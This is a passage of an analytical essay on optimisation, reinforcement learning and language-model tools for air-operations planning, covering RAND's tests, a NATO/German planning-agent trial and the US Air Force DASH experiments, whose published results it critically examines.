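Other shortcuts start with complete plans and improve them. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of plans, combines parts of the better ones, makes random changes and discards the worst. In auction methods, targets "bid" for weapons until no exchange improves the plan. Researchers keep refining these methods because battle leaves little time. A solution is typically needed within a few seconds, according to *Fully Tensorized GPU-accelerated Multi-population Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2025). Its method runs a similar population-based search on graphics processors and also tries to use as few weapons as possible. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) splits a version of the greedy calculation among many agents, with the aim of limiting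 the data they exchange.

Exact solvers use another approach, called branch and bound. The solver first drops the rule about whole numbers, so half an aircraft may fly one mission and half another. This easier problem is quick to solve, and the value of its solution is a ceiling that no real plan can exceed. The solver then splits the problem into cases, for example with and without a certain mission, and calculates a ceiling for each. It can discard any case whose ceiling is below the value of the best real plan found so far. If the staff stop the solver early, they still have a plan, and they know the most that further searching could add.

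### A whole day's missions, with tankers

A real air plan has to allocate aircraft, crews, bases, times and fuel as well as weapons. *Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control* tested a greedy method and a commercial solver on a simplified version of this problem. Planners had 50 possible missions for one day, each needing between one and seven aircraft, but only 20 aircraft of five types at eight bases, and four tankers. A plan's score was the total value of its missions. The greedy method started with the most valuable mission and worked down the list, scheduling each one if enough aircraft and fuel remained. The solver searched for the combination with the highest score.

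| | Greedy method | Exact solver |
|---|---|---|
| Running time on the full problem | 2 seconds | 10 hours |
| Shortfall from the best possible value | within 17% | within 2% |
| Top-priority missions scheduled | 19 | 21 |
| Missions refuelled per tanker flight | 2.6 | 7.5 |
| Small ten-mission problems solved perfectly | 46% | 100% |

Both methods scheduled about the same number of missions, but the greedy method lost value because it ignored how many aircraft each mission needed. It would commit a large share of the fleet to a mission that was only slightly more important than several smaller ones. The solver overtook it after about ten minutes and took more than nine more hours to gain the last 15 percentage points. RAND ran the test on an ordinary computer with a solver that is now several years old. Current software would be faster, but a major campaign would have far more than 50 missions.

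The solver and the greedy method differed most in how they used tankers. Suppose a tanker can stay in its orbit for four hours and give away 40 tonnes of fuel, and four groups of aircraft need ten tonnes each. One tanker flight is enough if all four groups pass within those four hours, but the force may need three or four flights if the groups are spread over the day. The solver moved the start times of missions in the same region closer together so that one tanker could serve several, while the greedy method did not search for ways to do this.

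The figure of 7.5 is probably optimistic, because the model assumed that refuelling takes no time, that any tanker can refuel any aircraft and that every aircraft is available all day. In reality, some aircraft take fuel through a rigid boom and others from a trailing hose, and a large group has to queue. An efficient tanker plan is also more fragile, because one tanker breakdown would affect seven or eight missions instead of two or three. Planners could set the solver to keep a tanker in reserve, but fewer missions would fly.

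Meeuwissen lists tanker planning among the tasks that take up most of the staff's time, because it involves so many restrictions, and he thinks AI is worth testing on it. It looks like a good candidate for optimisation because fuel, distance and time are measurable, the rules are mostly known, and a planner can check whether the result is feasible.

The two methods also work well together, because the greedy plan can serve as the solver's starting point. The staff then have a usable plan within seconds, and the solver improves it until they choose to stop. This is useful because a plan that took ten hours to perfect may be out of date before anybody flies it. Walsh, Menthe and colleagues (2021) report in *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*, the companion volume to RAND's technical study, that between 20% and 40% of sorties in the 1991 Gulf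 War changed between conception and execution.

A headquarters must also get its data into the solver. In *Joint All-Domain Command and Control for Modern Warfare*, Lingel, Hagen and colleagues (2020) found that American air operations centres relied heavily on Microsoft Office products, and on systems at several levels of secrecy that were not connected to each other. If the number of serviceable aircraft is in a spreadsheet on another network, somebody has to copy it across before the solver can use it, and again every time it changes.

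### Why the values are a commander's judgement

Engineers can estimate pᵢⱼ from weapon tests and past attacks, though perhaps poorly, but no test can measure Vⱼ. In the example, the depot is worth 10 and the bridge 6 because somebody decided that stopping the enemy's fuel mattered more than cutting the road. If the bridge were worth more than 8.75, the best plan in clear weather would change to one weapon on the depot and two on the bridge. That threshold can be calculated, but the commander has to decide whether the bridge is worth more or less than that.

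Adding up the values of the targets is also a judgement, because it assumes that each target's value doesn't depend on what happens to the others. If the fuel trucks have to cross the bridge, destroying the bridge makes the depot less important for a few days. Destroying one of two bridges over the same river may achieve little unless the other is destroyed too. The joint commander may also want one of them intact for a later advance, which no positive value can represent. Planners can add such links to the model, but only if they think of them.

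RAND's test used three tiers of mission value, spaced roughly logarithmically, so that each step up multiplied a mission's value by a large factor. With closer spacing, a solver would more readily drop an important mission in favour of several minor ones. The values were notional, and a real staff would need to agree on its own set.

Commanders must make a similar decision about risk to aircrew. *Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control* proposes giving every mission a risk score as well as a value. The solver finds the most valuable plan within a limit on total risk, then raises the limit slightly and repeats the search. The result is a curve of plans, none of which can gain value without adding risk. Which plan is best depends on how much risk the commander decides the day's objectives justify.

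The model can treat expected harm to civilians as a hard limit or as a penalty. A hard limit rules out any strike that exceeds it, however valuable the target, but a valuable enough target will outweigh any fixed penalty.

Adding a requirement sometimes leaves a plan's value unchanged. In one variant, RAND's solver had to avoid, where possible, building a mission from aircraft at several bases, since those crews might lose contact with each other. The average number of bases per mission fell from 1.9 to 1.4, while the total value of the plan stayed exactly the same. Several plans had tied for the highest score, and the original formula did not favor the one that would survive a loss of communications. An experienced planner might have seen at once why that plan was better. It seems most useful to have the program search for plans and have people find what is wrong with them and add the missing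 requirements.

### The German-led study of composite air operations

The study "AI in AirC2 Planning and Education, Training, Exercise and Evaluation" is the best-documented NATO attempt to build part of an air plan with machine learning. It started in late 2017 under the German Air Force, with experts from the French Air Force, NATO's Allied Command Transformation and the Joint Air Power Competence Centre. Germany and France hoped to free staff for other work and give commanders more options. The project expanded in November 2018, when CAE, a Canadian training and simulation company, received a contract to supply analysis and a demonstrator.

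The team chose its problem after watching and interviewing planners from the different branches during a demanding headquarters exercise in 2019 (Pilgaard, 2020, *Exploiting AI in Command and Control of the Air Battlespace*). Planning for electronic warfare and for defensive fighters was very hard, but planners of offensive composite air operations (COMAOs) had the most stressful job. They were scarce, had little time and needed a great deal of data to coordinate many kinds of aircraft. The team considered software that would assess risks and benefits or help planners understand the situation, but chose software that would create options.

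It built an agent, a program that observes an environment and acts in it, and trained the agent by reinforcement learning. The agent received parameters for a COMAO, such as the available aircraft and the rules for using them, and earned a reward for beating an opponent in the air battle. Experienced planners were to select the data, test the agent regularly and check its plans against the rules of engagement. Pilgaard wrote before the trial, so he describes the intended method. According to Meeuwissen, the agent had learned from thousands of scenarios by the time of the trial. The demonstrator's software came from the Bundeswehr University in Munich.

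The trial took place in February 2022 at Kalkar Sky, a computer-assisted exercise to certify the German air headquarters for NATO's high-readiness force. The agent worked from the same data as the human planners. It matched aircraft and weapons to targets, chose routes and responded to the enemy's known forces. It produced a limited air plan for any mission within 30 seconds, and the staff could change its parameters to get several courses of action quickly. The exercise commander could then choose between these and the human planners' proposals.

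The plan's limits matter as much as the 30 seconds. The agent attacked only known targets, with no night operations and no weather limits, so a cloud like the one in the example could not have affected its plan. The trial did not evaluate tankers or defensive fighters in detail, nor the moves of enemy aircraft that exercise staff normally control. Meeuwissen suggests that human planners could use the agent's plan as a baseline and add timings, scheduling and the links between missions. The agent apparently did the matching and routing but left most of the synchronisation to the planners, and a shared timetable is much of what makes an air operation composite.

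Meeuwissen calls the agent successful but notes that the test was very small. He doesn't report how long the human planners took, how often the commander preferred the agent's plan, or whether either kind of plan did better in simulation. The trial therefore shows that a trained agent can quickly draft a simple strike package, but it gives no evidence that the draft was as good as a human one or that planners saved time after checking and completing it.

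Afterwards the German Air Force looked for partners, because procurement could not continue until more NATO nations supported the project. The project's supporters discussed the results at a technology exhibition at Ramstein and at a NATO interoperability event in Dresden in March 2024. When Meeuwissen wrote, the university was still improving the software on better hardware, which might later allow the software to cover the missing parts. No further steps were planned, and the organisers hoped a team in NATO would take over the work.

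### What an agent learns about an enemy

A reinforcement-learning agent learns from a simulator that models both physics and the enemy's behaviour. The physics includes how much fuel a climb uses, how far a missile can fly and which valleys hide an aircraft from radar. If the engineers modelled these correctly, what the agent learns about them will hold in a real war. But the engineers had to invent the enemy's behaviour from intelligence, doctrine and guesswork. Walsh and colleagues note that models of an adversary's behaviour are less mature than models based on physics.

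An agent trained in a simulator cannot distinguish tactics that would work in combat from those that work only in the simulator. If simulated radar crews always switch off when a missile comes towards them, the agent will learn that one cheap missile silences a whole battery and will build its plans around this. But real crews may have learned to stay on the air for a few more seconds or to move. Statisticians call this problem overfitting. The model does well on the cases it trained on by exploiting features that do not exist elsewhere.

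Good results in training can mislead. Suppose an attack can fly north or south, and the enemy can put its one missile battery on either route. An aircraft survives with probability 0.9 if it avoids the battery and 0.5 if it meets it. In the simulator, the battery is in the north 80% of the time, so an agent trained there learns always to fly south and survives with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. A planner who chooses the route by coin toss survives with probability 0.7, so the agent looks better. But a real enemy who notices the agent's habit will move the battery south, and the agent's chance of survival will fall to 0.5. The coin-tosser's chance will still be 0.7, because the enemy cannot predict which route the planner will choose.

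More practice against the same simulated enemy does not help, since it only strengthens the agent's estimate that south is safe. Engineers can vary the enemy's equipment and tactics during training, or train a second agent to play the enemy and look for weaknesses. They can also reserve some simulated enemies for testing. The best method is to have experienced officers play the enemy and try to beat the agent. These methods reduce overfitting to one opponent, but every simulated enemy still has only the weapons and options built into the model, so results should be read with that limit in mind. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics* (2025), for example, splits the task between a program that commands and programs that fly the individual aircraft, and looks for courses of action that succeed "within preset simulations".

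Human planners have a version of the same problem, since they also train in exercises against opponents scripted by their own side. But they can notice when an enemy behaves strangely and reason about why. Pilgaard thought the main weakness of the agent of his time was that it could not easily adapt its reasoning to new environments and scenarios, so it would need a lot of human help.

An agent can learn bad tactics from its reward even if the simulated enemy is realistic. If it earns points for destroying targets and loses none when its own aircraft are shot down, it will sacrifice aircraft freely. In *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained agents on very simple missions against air defences. They warn that reward functions can change an agent's behaviour drastically and often unexpectedly. Like Vⱼ in the assignment formula, the reward expresses what the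 commander wants. The reward is harder to check, because a planner can read a list of target values but has to watch the trained agent to see what a reward function leads to.

### Which methods suit which problems

Walsh and colleagues tried to make the choice of method systematic. They listed ten features that make a problem difficult, including speed, scarce data, incomplete information and high stakes, then rated ten games and ten military command processes on each feature. The typical game had two or three of these features, while the typical command process had nine. Success at chess or StarCraft is therefore weak evidence that a method will work in a headquarters.

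They also listed eight capabilities that a method may have, such as speed of computation, robustness in unexpected conditions and the ability to explain its answers. They invited 50 AI researchers to judge which capabilities each difficulty requires. Of the 80 possible pairs, the panel rated 36 as extremely important. It judged robustness essential for nine of the ten difficulties, but gave much less weight to finding the optimal answer. Nineteen of the experts commented that optimality is meaningless if the goals are unclear, and a similar number said the same of problems with many unknowns.

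RAND scores each method by multiplying the two ratings for each of the 36 pairs and adding up the results. For air attack planning, the exact solver scored 176, the greedy method 199 and the combination of both 200. The greedy method scored higher than the exact solver almost entirely because of its speed. Favoring the faster method may be right for a staff that has to replan every hour, but the exact solver found clearly better plans in the test, and the doctrine allows 24 hours.

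The scoring also gives an odd result for chess. A traditional program scored 85 and AlphaZero, which plays far better, scored only 33, because the traditional program is easier to explain and verify. Walsh and colleagues reply that their method is meant for real problems, where playing strength is not all that matters. That is reasonable, but it means the score measures how well a method's general properties fit a problem and is a poor guide to how well the method will perform. The list of questions seems more useful than the totals, and a one-point lead does not show that the combined method is better.

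A later RAND study, *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Scholl, Briggs and colleagues, 2024), compared reinforcement learning with conventional optimisation for planning the route of one group of aircraft through enemy air defences. Reinforcement learning typically did worse, which did not surprise the researchers because optimisation is designed for well-defined problems that do not change. Reinforcement learning could respond better when the situation changed, for instance when an unexpected missile battery appeared. *Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems* (Bunch, Hou and colleagues, 2024) advises the Pentagon to begin with narrow tools for small problems, and to find out first where reinforcement learning is better than existing technology.

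For most of the daily plan, a staff would do better with a solver than with a trained agent, because the targets, aircraft and tankers are known the evening before and planners can inspect and correct the constraints. Scholl and colleagues recommend reinforcement learning for rerouting uncrewed aircraft when a new threat appears, with operators reviewing the routes. The software could run on board the drone or at a headquarters, which could send a new flight plan within seconds. Even a mediocre route may get the drone out of danger and give operators time to work out a better one by their usual methods.

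## Generating courses of action during the battle

Suppose the aircraft sent to strike the fuel depot have taken off when a sensor detects an enemy missile battery that moved overnight and now covers their route. A battle manager has a few minutes to decide whether to attack, jam or avoid the battery, which forces could do so, and what fuel and protection they would need.

The US Air Force tests AI tools for such decisions in its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments, and reports large gains in speed and in the number of options generated. In one experiment, the best tool also produced a far higher share of workable plans than people did. How much these results mean depends on what each experiment compared.

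### The Transformational Model

The experiments are based on the Transformational Model, which breaks C2 down into small decisions and lists the information each one requires. Colonel Jonathan Zall's team began building it in 2022 for the Advanced Battle Management System, the Air Force's programme to connect sensors and weapons across the services. DefenseScoop's *Air Force develops new model for battle management* reported that officials thought companies were demonstrating technology based on flawed or outdated ideas of battle management, which could lead commanders to make bad decisions faster.

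The model has 52 subfunctions in four areas (battle command, battle planning, battle analysis and battle management), and 13 of them belong to battle management, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. This is why some accounts give the model 52 decisions and others 13 steps. Zall presented the 13 first, in September 2022. Generating courses of action is one of them. SIGNAL Media's *Air Force Pursues ABMS Modeling Effort* gives other examples, including reading orders and plans, searching an area and applying priorities.

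The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Information (RFI) for DAF Generate Battle COAs Sprint Week* (2024) derives these 13 subfunctions from five assumptions: no two things are in the same state at the same time, forces are unevenly spread, the situation changes, information is incomplete and inaccurate, and missions are complex while resources are limited. Few officers would dispute these, but assumptions this general can hardly determine where one decision ends and the next begins, so the designers probably relied a good deal on their own judgement in arriving at 13.

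Dividing the work this way lets a company write a tool for a single decision in a week or two, and lets the Air Force test it and use the results to specify what it wants to buy. But the decisions depend on each other. The best weapon for a target may be unable to reach it without a tanker, but a later function searches for the tanker. The greedy method of assigning weapons can go wrong for a similar reason. A tool that passes on a ranked list reduces this problem, since the next tool can fall back on the second choice.

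### From a tasking to a ranked list

Three of the 13 functions cover most of what happens to the missile battery in the example. "Perceive actionable entity" means working out which actions against an object are possible, permitted and desirable. For the battery, these might be destroying it, jamming it or flying around it. "Match effectors" means finding and ranking the units that could carry out each action, such as fighters, warships or cyber units.

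"Generate battle courses of action" takes one match, such as two fighters with glide bombs to destroy the battery, and adds everything else the fighters need, which may include a tanker, a jammer and a drone to confirm the battery's position. The laboratory's 2024 notice describes the output as a web of events. The web must also cover where every participant ends up afterwards. It may contain several routes, and the tool should estimate the usefulness, cost and risk of each.

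DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* describes what operators saw in the second experiment. When a tasking appeared in the battle managers' system, the company's software copied it and displayed a ranked list of available effectors, often with reasons for the ranking. The battle manager then chose an effector.

Ranking the options is difficult. The call for proposals for that experiment, listed on BidNet Direct, specifies a "partially ordered set" of matches, in which some pairs of options may have no fixed order. The invented figures below illustrate why.

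| Option against the battery | Time until attack | Chance of destroying it |
|---|---|---|
| A: fighters already nearby | 12 minutes | 70% |
| B: cruise missiles from a ship | 25 minutes | 85% |
| C: fighters from a distant patrol | 20 minutes | 60% |

Option A is faster than C and more likely to work, so a program can rank it higher whatever the commander's priorities are. B is slower than A but more likely to work, so the program can't rank the two until someone decides how much speed matters. B is too late if the strike aircraft will come within the battery's range in 15 minutes, but it is the better option if they can wait beside a tanker.

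The commander's intent should settle such cases, but it usually reaches the staff as prose. A person or a program has to turn it into weights, and choosing them is a judgement, as is setting the target values in the assignment formula. The Air Force reports that the tools ranked options by the commander's intent but has not explained how they translated it.

Officials insist that a person makes the final choice, but the terms they use can mislead. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, uses "on the loop" to mean that the computer makes and prioritises all the recommendations and the person makes some final decisions. Like Verney and Vinçotte, he distinguishes "in the loop" from "on the loop" by who develops the options, so a person "on the loop" may still have to approve every action.

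### The first experiments

The Air Force held a forerunner to DASH in September 2024. Eight company teams and one military team spent three days adapting software that generates courses of action, and operators tried it for two days. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who then led the Air Force team, said that the results "certainly exceeded human ability" but that the data did not yet allow final conclusions. According to Debora Henley's *Optimizing decision advantage through human-machine team experimentation*, he also said that some teams had produced software that made the decision for the human. Henley works for the public affairs office of an Air Force command and control wing and wrote most of the official accounts of these experiments.

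DASH 1 followed in Las Vegas in April 2025 and tested "perceive actionable entity". Four company teams and a military team wrote the tools, and American and Canadian air battle managers used them in a simulated battle. The battle managers first worked through a scenario with only their usual equipment, then faced similar but not identical scenarios with the new tools.

With the tools, the average decision time fell to about a seventh, according to *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025). The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people working alone and generated three times as many valid solutions. Cannon said that its errors were "on par with human error". If he meant the error rate, the software also produced about three times as many invalid solutions, which someone had to recognise.

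The order of the two phases may have inflated the gain. By the second phase, the battle managers had practised on a similar problem, so they would probably have been faster even without software. The usual remedy is to have half the crews start with the tools and half without them, but Henley describes a fixed order. Practice could account for part of the sevenfold gain but is unlikely to account for all of it. The second set of scenarios may also have been easier or harder than the first.

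### DASH 2 and its conflicting numbers

In July 2025, DASH 2 tested "match effectors" with six company teams and one military team. Developers watched crews work without AI, then built tools and improved them between 45-minute simulations. The available forces included army missile defence batteries, navy destroyers, satellites and cyber units, all of which air battle managers rarely use.

Ohlund reported that the machines made recommendations sixteen times faster than people and produced thirty times as many solutions. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* also gives the thirtyfold figure, and a time of less than ten seconds. But Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on Ohlund's team, gave different numbers in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

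| Account | People's time | Software's time | Gain in speed | Number of options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohlund | not given | not given | 16 times | 30 times as many |
| Department of War | not given | under 10 seconds | not given | 30 times as many |
| General Claude | 16 minutes | about 8 seconds | 120 times (calculated) | 10 against 3 |
| A participating airman | about 10 minutes | "much faster" | not given | not given |

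Sixteen minutes is 120 times as long as eight seconds, but ten options are only about three times as many as three. Possibly the software took eight seconds and the battle manager spent most of a minute reading and choosing, which would make about a minute in total, a sixteenth of 16 minutes. But Ohlund applied his figure to the machines' recommendations, which counts against this explanation. General Claude began his answer with "I think", so he may have confused a ratio of 16 with a time of 16 minutes.

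The reported numbers of options may not measure the same thing. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If that was thirty times the human output, people produced about ten per problem rather than three. Perhaps the software showed operators only its ten best. Without knowing which problems and teams went into each average, readers can rely only on the finding that all the accounts support, that the tools cut the time needed to produce options from minutes to seconds.

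A system can also generate 300 options from only a few ideas. Three possible actions, ten effectors, five combinations of support and two routes give 3 × 10 × 5 × 2 = 300. Many of these plans would differ only in which tanker the fighters use. Some variety is still valuable, and suggesting a different kind of asset could be more useful than a hundred variations on the same flight. One sergeant told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft, although a satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger.

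No one can read 6,000 options in an hour, so the quality of the first few matters most. About 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, but the published accounts do not give the rate for its top-ranked options.

According to Ohlund, a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%. At least two thirds of the invalid recommendations therefore had the same cause. This makes the tool easier for the developer to fix, but until it is fixed, a battle manager is more likely to receive several invalid options at once. If errors were independent, the top three options would all be invalid in about 3% of cases (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), but this could rise to as much as 30% if all three depended on the same faulty assumption.

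### The infrared weapon in cloud

General Claude gave the example of software that recommends a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather. An infrared sensor detects heat, and water droplets in cloud absorb and scatter the radiation coming from the target. The weapon may therefore never find the target, and the attack would then fail even if the aircraft were close, the weapon powerful enough and the target correctly identified.

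In this case the software left out a condition, as the assignment formula does if nobody enters the weather. Any type of program can make this mistake, including one that contains no language model. The War Zone's headline calls such mistakes hallucinations, a term for false content that a language model makes up, but the weapon, the target and the cloud were all real.

Developers could add a rule that excludes infrared weapons when there is cloud between the aircraft and the target. The rule would need a forecast for the target area at the time of the attack, because the weather may change after planning. It would also correct only this error. Smoke can interfere with laser guidance and jamming with satellite guidance, so each type of weapon would need its own rule. General Claude said that two weeks were too short to build in such checks and that he expected later versions to include them.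 Until then, he said, a person must make sure that each option is viable.

The crews also saw tools give inaccurate results or fail to recognise a message. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, took this as a sign that the Air Force should organise its data better. Companies struggled to combine the data sources and asked to receive the data earlier. More time would therefore help with some of the errors, but only if the developers also received better data.

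### DASH 3: 97% against 48%

In the third experiment, in September 2025, seven teams wrote software to generate full courses of action, and American, Canadian and British personnel worked on the same kinds of problems. Some were ordinary air force tasks, such as planning a strike or rerouting aircraft from a damaged base. Others were less familiar, such as protecting a disabled, drifting navy ship.

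In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with only 48% of the plans people made. People took about 19 minutes, while the software took less than a minute. Ohlund described the software's recommendations as up to 90% faster, although a fall from 19 minutes to under one minute is a reduction of about 95% or more.

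The Air Force has not published the number of plans behind these percentages, but chance alone probably does not explain the gap. If evaluators had judged only 33 machine plans and 25 human plans, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 85% to 99% for the software and 30% to 67% for people. This calculation treats each plan as independent, so the intervals are probably too narrow if the same crew or program made several of the plans. The larger uncertainty is about what the Air Force compared.

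The 97% is the score of the best of several tools, and the Air Force has not released the other tools' scores. Picking the winner after the test makes it look better than it is. Suppose seven tools each have a true validity rate of 85% and evaluators judge 30 plans from each. The highest of the seven scores will average about 93% by luck alone. This effect could add some points to the winner's score, but not enough to explain the gap between 48% and 97%.

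The human score probably understates what trained people can do. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, Ohlund said the organisers had deliberately taken operators outside their normal training and put them under pressure, with an hour to work on the problems. Most participants knew air operations but not the other services' capabilities. One was an enlisted airman with two years of training and no experience with electronic warfare.

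The experiment also used unclassified approximations of real weapons data, so that companies could take part without months of security checks. Battle managers could therefore rely less on what they knew about their own aircraft and missiles. Everyone received a briefing of about 20 pages, with tables showing how likely each weapon was to defeat a given target. The best software used all of this information, while people forgot or misremembered some of it.

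The winning company's developers spent hours preparing this material before the clock started. They standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form their program could process. This is legitimate engineering, and any useful tool will need it. But in a real headquarters, reports arrive late, contradict each other and use different formats, and nobody can clean them all in advance.

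Ohlund also said that his team had seen no hallucinations. That is plausible, because a program that draws its answers from a small, verified data set is less likely to hallucinate. But the absence of hallucinations doesn't rule out the kind of error seen in DASH 2. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so organisers announced its effects by hand, for example by declaring an airfield closed or a flight delayed. A closed airfield tests whether a plan can change, but not whether the software accounts for cloud over the target blocking an infrared weapon's sensor.

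Officials differ on how important weather was in this experiment. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the host unit, told SIGNAL Media that the crews had to work through it and the organisers had to incorporate it correctly. Ohlund said it was not a primary focus. Either way, the 97% should not be read as a success rate in bad weather.

The published comparison sets software working alone against people working alone, even though the series is about teams of both. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model* (2025), the organisers wanted to know how many decision opportunities the team recognised or missed, how fast and accurately it decided, and how confident the operator was in the result. But the public account reports speed and errors for each side separately, and describes operators' growing trust through a few quotations.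 One operator, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. The time she and her colleagues needed to complete those drafts would measure the tool's value better than the time the tool took to produce them.

The result still matters, because commanders in a real war would also face unfamiliar problems under pressure. With clean data and clear constraints, software can probably track more fuel figures, weapon ranges and timings than a tired crew can. It is still unclear whether it would also beat experienced battle managers on tasks they know well. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that the experimenters had "just grasped the edge" of generating courses of action.

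### MASH and the orchestrator

In May 2026 the Air Force tested three functions together in an experiment called MASH, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Six companies and a military team supplied the tools. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, each simulation used three tools from different developers in sequence. The first proposed actions against an object, the second ranked the forces that could carry them out, and the third built the courses of action.

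The Air Force Research Laboratory wrote a program called the orchestrator to link the tools. It passes each tool's output to the next and makes sure that they use compatible data and a shared vocabulary. Without a shared vocabulary, one company might use "available" for any aircraft on the ground with a crew, while another uses it only for an aircraft that is also fuelled and armed. Operators saw the same display whichever companies' tools were running. This arrangement lets the government replace one tool without rebuilding the rest, so it need not depend on a single supplier.

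But a chain of tools can also pass on mistakes. If each of three tools gives a usable result 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will do so in only 73% of cases. A later tool may detect some earlier mistakes, such as a top ranking for fighters that no tanker can support, but it cannot easily detect that the first tool misidentified the target. The 97% figure from DASH 3 covers only the last function in the chain, and the Air Force has not published a validity rate for the whole chain.

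The main figure from MASH comes from one participant, Captain Adam Sochia. He says in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, and could complete five or six with the tool. If he meant in the same amount of time, each tasking took about ten minutes. That is a large improvement, but the earlier tools generated options in seconds. People presumably spent most of the ten minutes reading, checking and choosing, in which case faster software would save little more time.

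The team had also practised for a week. Elizabeth Frost, the laboratory's lead for the experiment, reported that the number and quality of courses of action rose markedly in the second week, after developers responded to operators' comments. Better software and better-trained operators would both have this effect, and her account does not separate them. Ohlund said the data analysis was still under way and early trends resembled the previous results.

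A plan made quickly may still need approval. Ohlund pointed out that an air battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber action and can only prepare options for the commander who does. If that commander is in another headquarters, requesting approval may use up the minutes saved in planning, as happened with Mullah Omar's convoy in 2001.

### Plans against an enemy who reacts

Evaluators in these experiments judged whether a course of action was workable, which is a minimum standard. A plan to attack an empty launcher with four fighters may be workable and still waste the fighters, and a sound plan may fail because the enemy moves. The published results do not include targets destroyed, aircraft lost or missions completed against an opponent who was free to respond. They also do not show whether commanders chose better courses of action when they had more to choose from.

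Nobody appears to have published a technical report on DASH or MASH with sample sizes and scoring rules, so important details are unknown, including who judged the plans and whether the judges knew which came from software. Whether a plan is "tactically valid" is partly a matter of opinion, and an evaluator who has watched a company improve its tool for two weeks may rate its plans more generously than one who sees unmarked plans in random order. The Air Force collected much more than it has released. It intended to give the results of the 2024 forerunner to participants and government staff, and in DASH 2 its researchers also measured workload and teamwork.

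*IFPV* (2026) describes a system in which several language-model agents write an operational plan and a simulated adversary tests it. Mission success was 19.4% higher, and average operational cost 41.7% lower, than with a language model that wrote the whole plan in one step. The comparison involved no human planners, so it doesn't show that the system would help an experienced crew. The simulated adversary is also a model, so a plan may succeed by exploiting patterns in its behavior, as an agent trained by reinforcement learning can.

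The Air Force has begun to move in this direction by scheduling a DASH for 13 to 23 July 2026 on another of the 13 functions, "posture and sustain assets". An automated summary of the solicitation in G2Xchange's *Call 02 DASH* (2026) lists three tasks for the software: finding gaps, weighing trade-offs and assessing the enemy's possible counter-moves. It lists a maximum award of $36,000 per participant, which is enough for a prototype but not a finished military system.

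This is probably the experiment the Air Force reported in September 2026, though the Air Force did not name the function in its account. A Space Force officer led a mixed crew, and the scenarios included changes to the rules of engagement during the battle. Ohlund said the work had focused on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and that crews faced ambiguous problems with no perfect answer.

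A test of this kind should make it harder for software to score well by memorizing data. A tanker in the most efficient position may be the first thing the enemy attacks, so a good tool would have to balance efficiency against the enemy's likely next move. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that the laboratory's software measured the runs with and without the companies' tools in real time and showed the results to developers and operators, but the article does not include the measurements.

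## Language models as staff assistants

The tools in the DASH experiments produced ranked lists and timed plans, but much of a headquarters' work produces prose, such as intelligence summaries, briefings and orders. Officers spend hours reading one document to write another. Language models suit this work because they accept questions in ordinary language and return readable text. They can also act as a front end to planning software, so that officers type a request instead of filling in a form.

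### From a question to a draft

A language model produces text one fragment at a time by calculating a probability for every possible next fragment and selecting one. A setting called temperature controls how often it selects something other than the most likely fragment, so the same question can get different answers. Training gives the model general knowledge up to a certain date, but not current information such as this morning's fuel stocks.

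Engineers fill that gap with retrieval. A program cuts the headquarters' doctrine, orders and reports into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects have similar numbers. It converts the officer's question in the same way, finds the closest passages and adds them to the prompt, the text that the model continues. The search can return last week's runway report instead of today's, because both may match the question equally well.

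Engineers let the model call other programs for calculations. The model writes a request in a fixed format that names a tool and its inputs, then ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt. An assistant can send a fuel question to a fuel calculator, or a target list to a solver, and put the results into sentences.

*Conversational AI as a Cognitive Accelerator* (Delaporte, 2026) describes a demonstration of how Palantir combines these parts. A vision algorithm detects unusual activity, and the assistant helps the analyst work out what kind of enemy unit it might be. The assistant then lists options such as an air strike, artillery or a ground team, and suggests routes and jamming support. The demonstration shows what the interface can do but not how often the assistant misidentifies a unit.

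### Eight aircraft and a damaged runway

One task in DASH 3 was to reroute aircraft from a damaged base. Suppose eight fighters are flying home when an enemy missile craters their runway. Each has 2.4 tonnes of fuel left, cruises at 800 km/h, burns three tonnes an hour and must land with at least 0.6 tonnes. An officer asks the assistant for three options.

Retrieval finds the rules for diversions and the latest reports from two other bases. Base B is 300 km away with parking for six aircraft, and Base C is 430 km away with parking for twelve. The fuel calculator shows the eight fighters would land with about 1.3 tonnes of fuel left at B or 0.8 at C. The model drafts three options: send all eight to C, send six to B and two to a tanker, or send all eight to B and park two on a taxiway. It recommends C and drafts the order.

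With a headwind of 100 km/h, the flight to C would take 37 minutes instead of 32, and the fighters would land with 0.56 tonnes of fuel, less than the required reserve. If nobody entered the wind into the calculator, the draft would still recommend C. An officer who knows about the wind can find the error in a minute by running the calculation again, but cannot check other parts of the draft this way.

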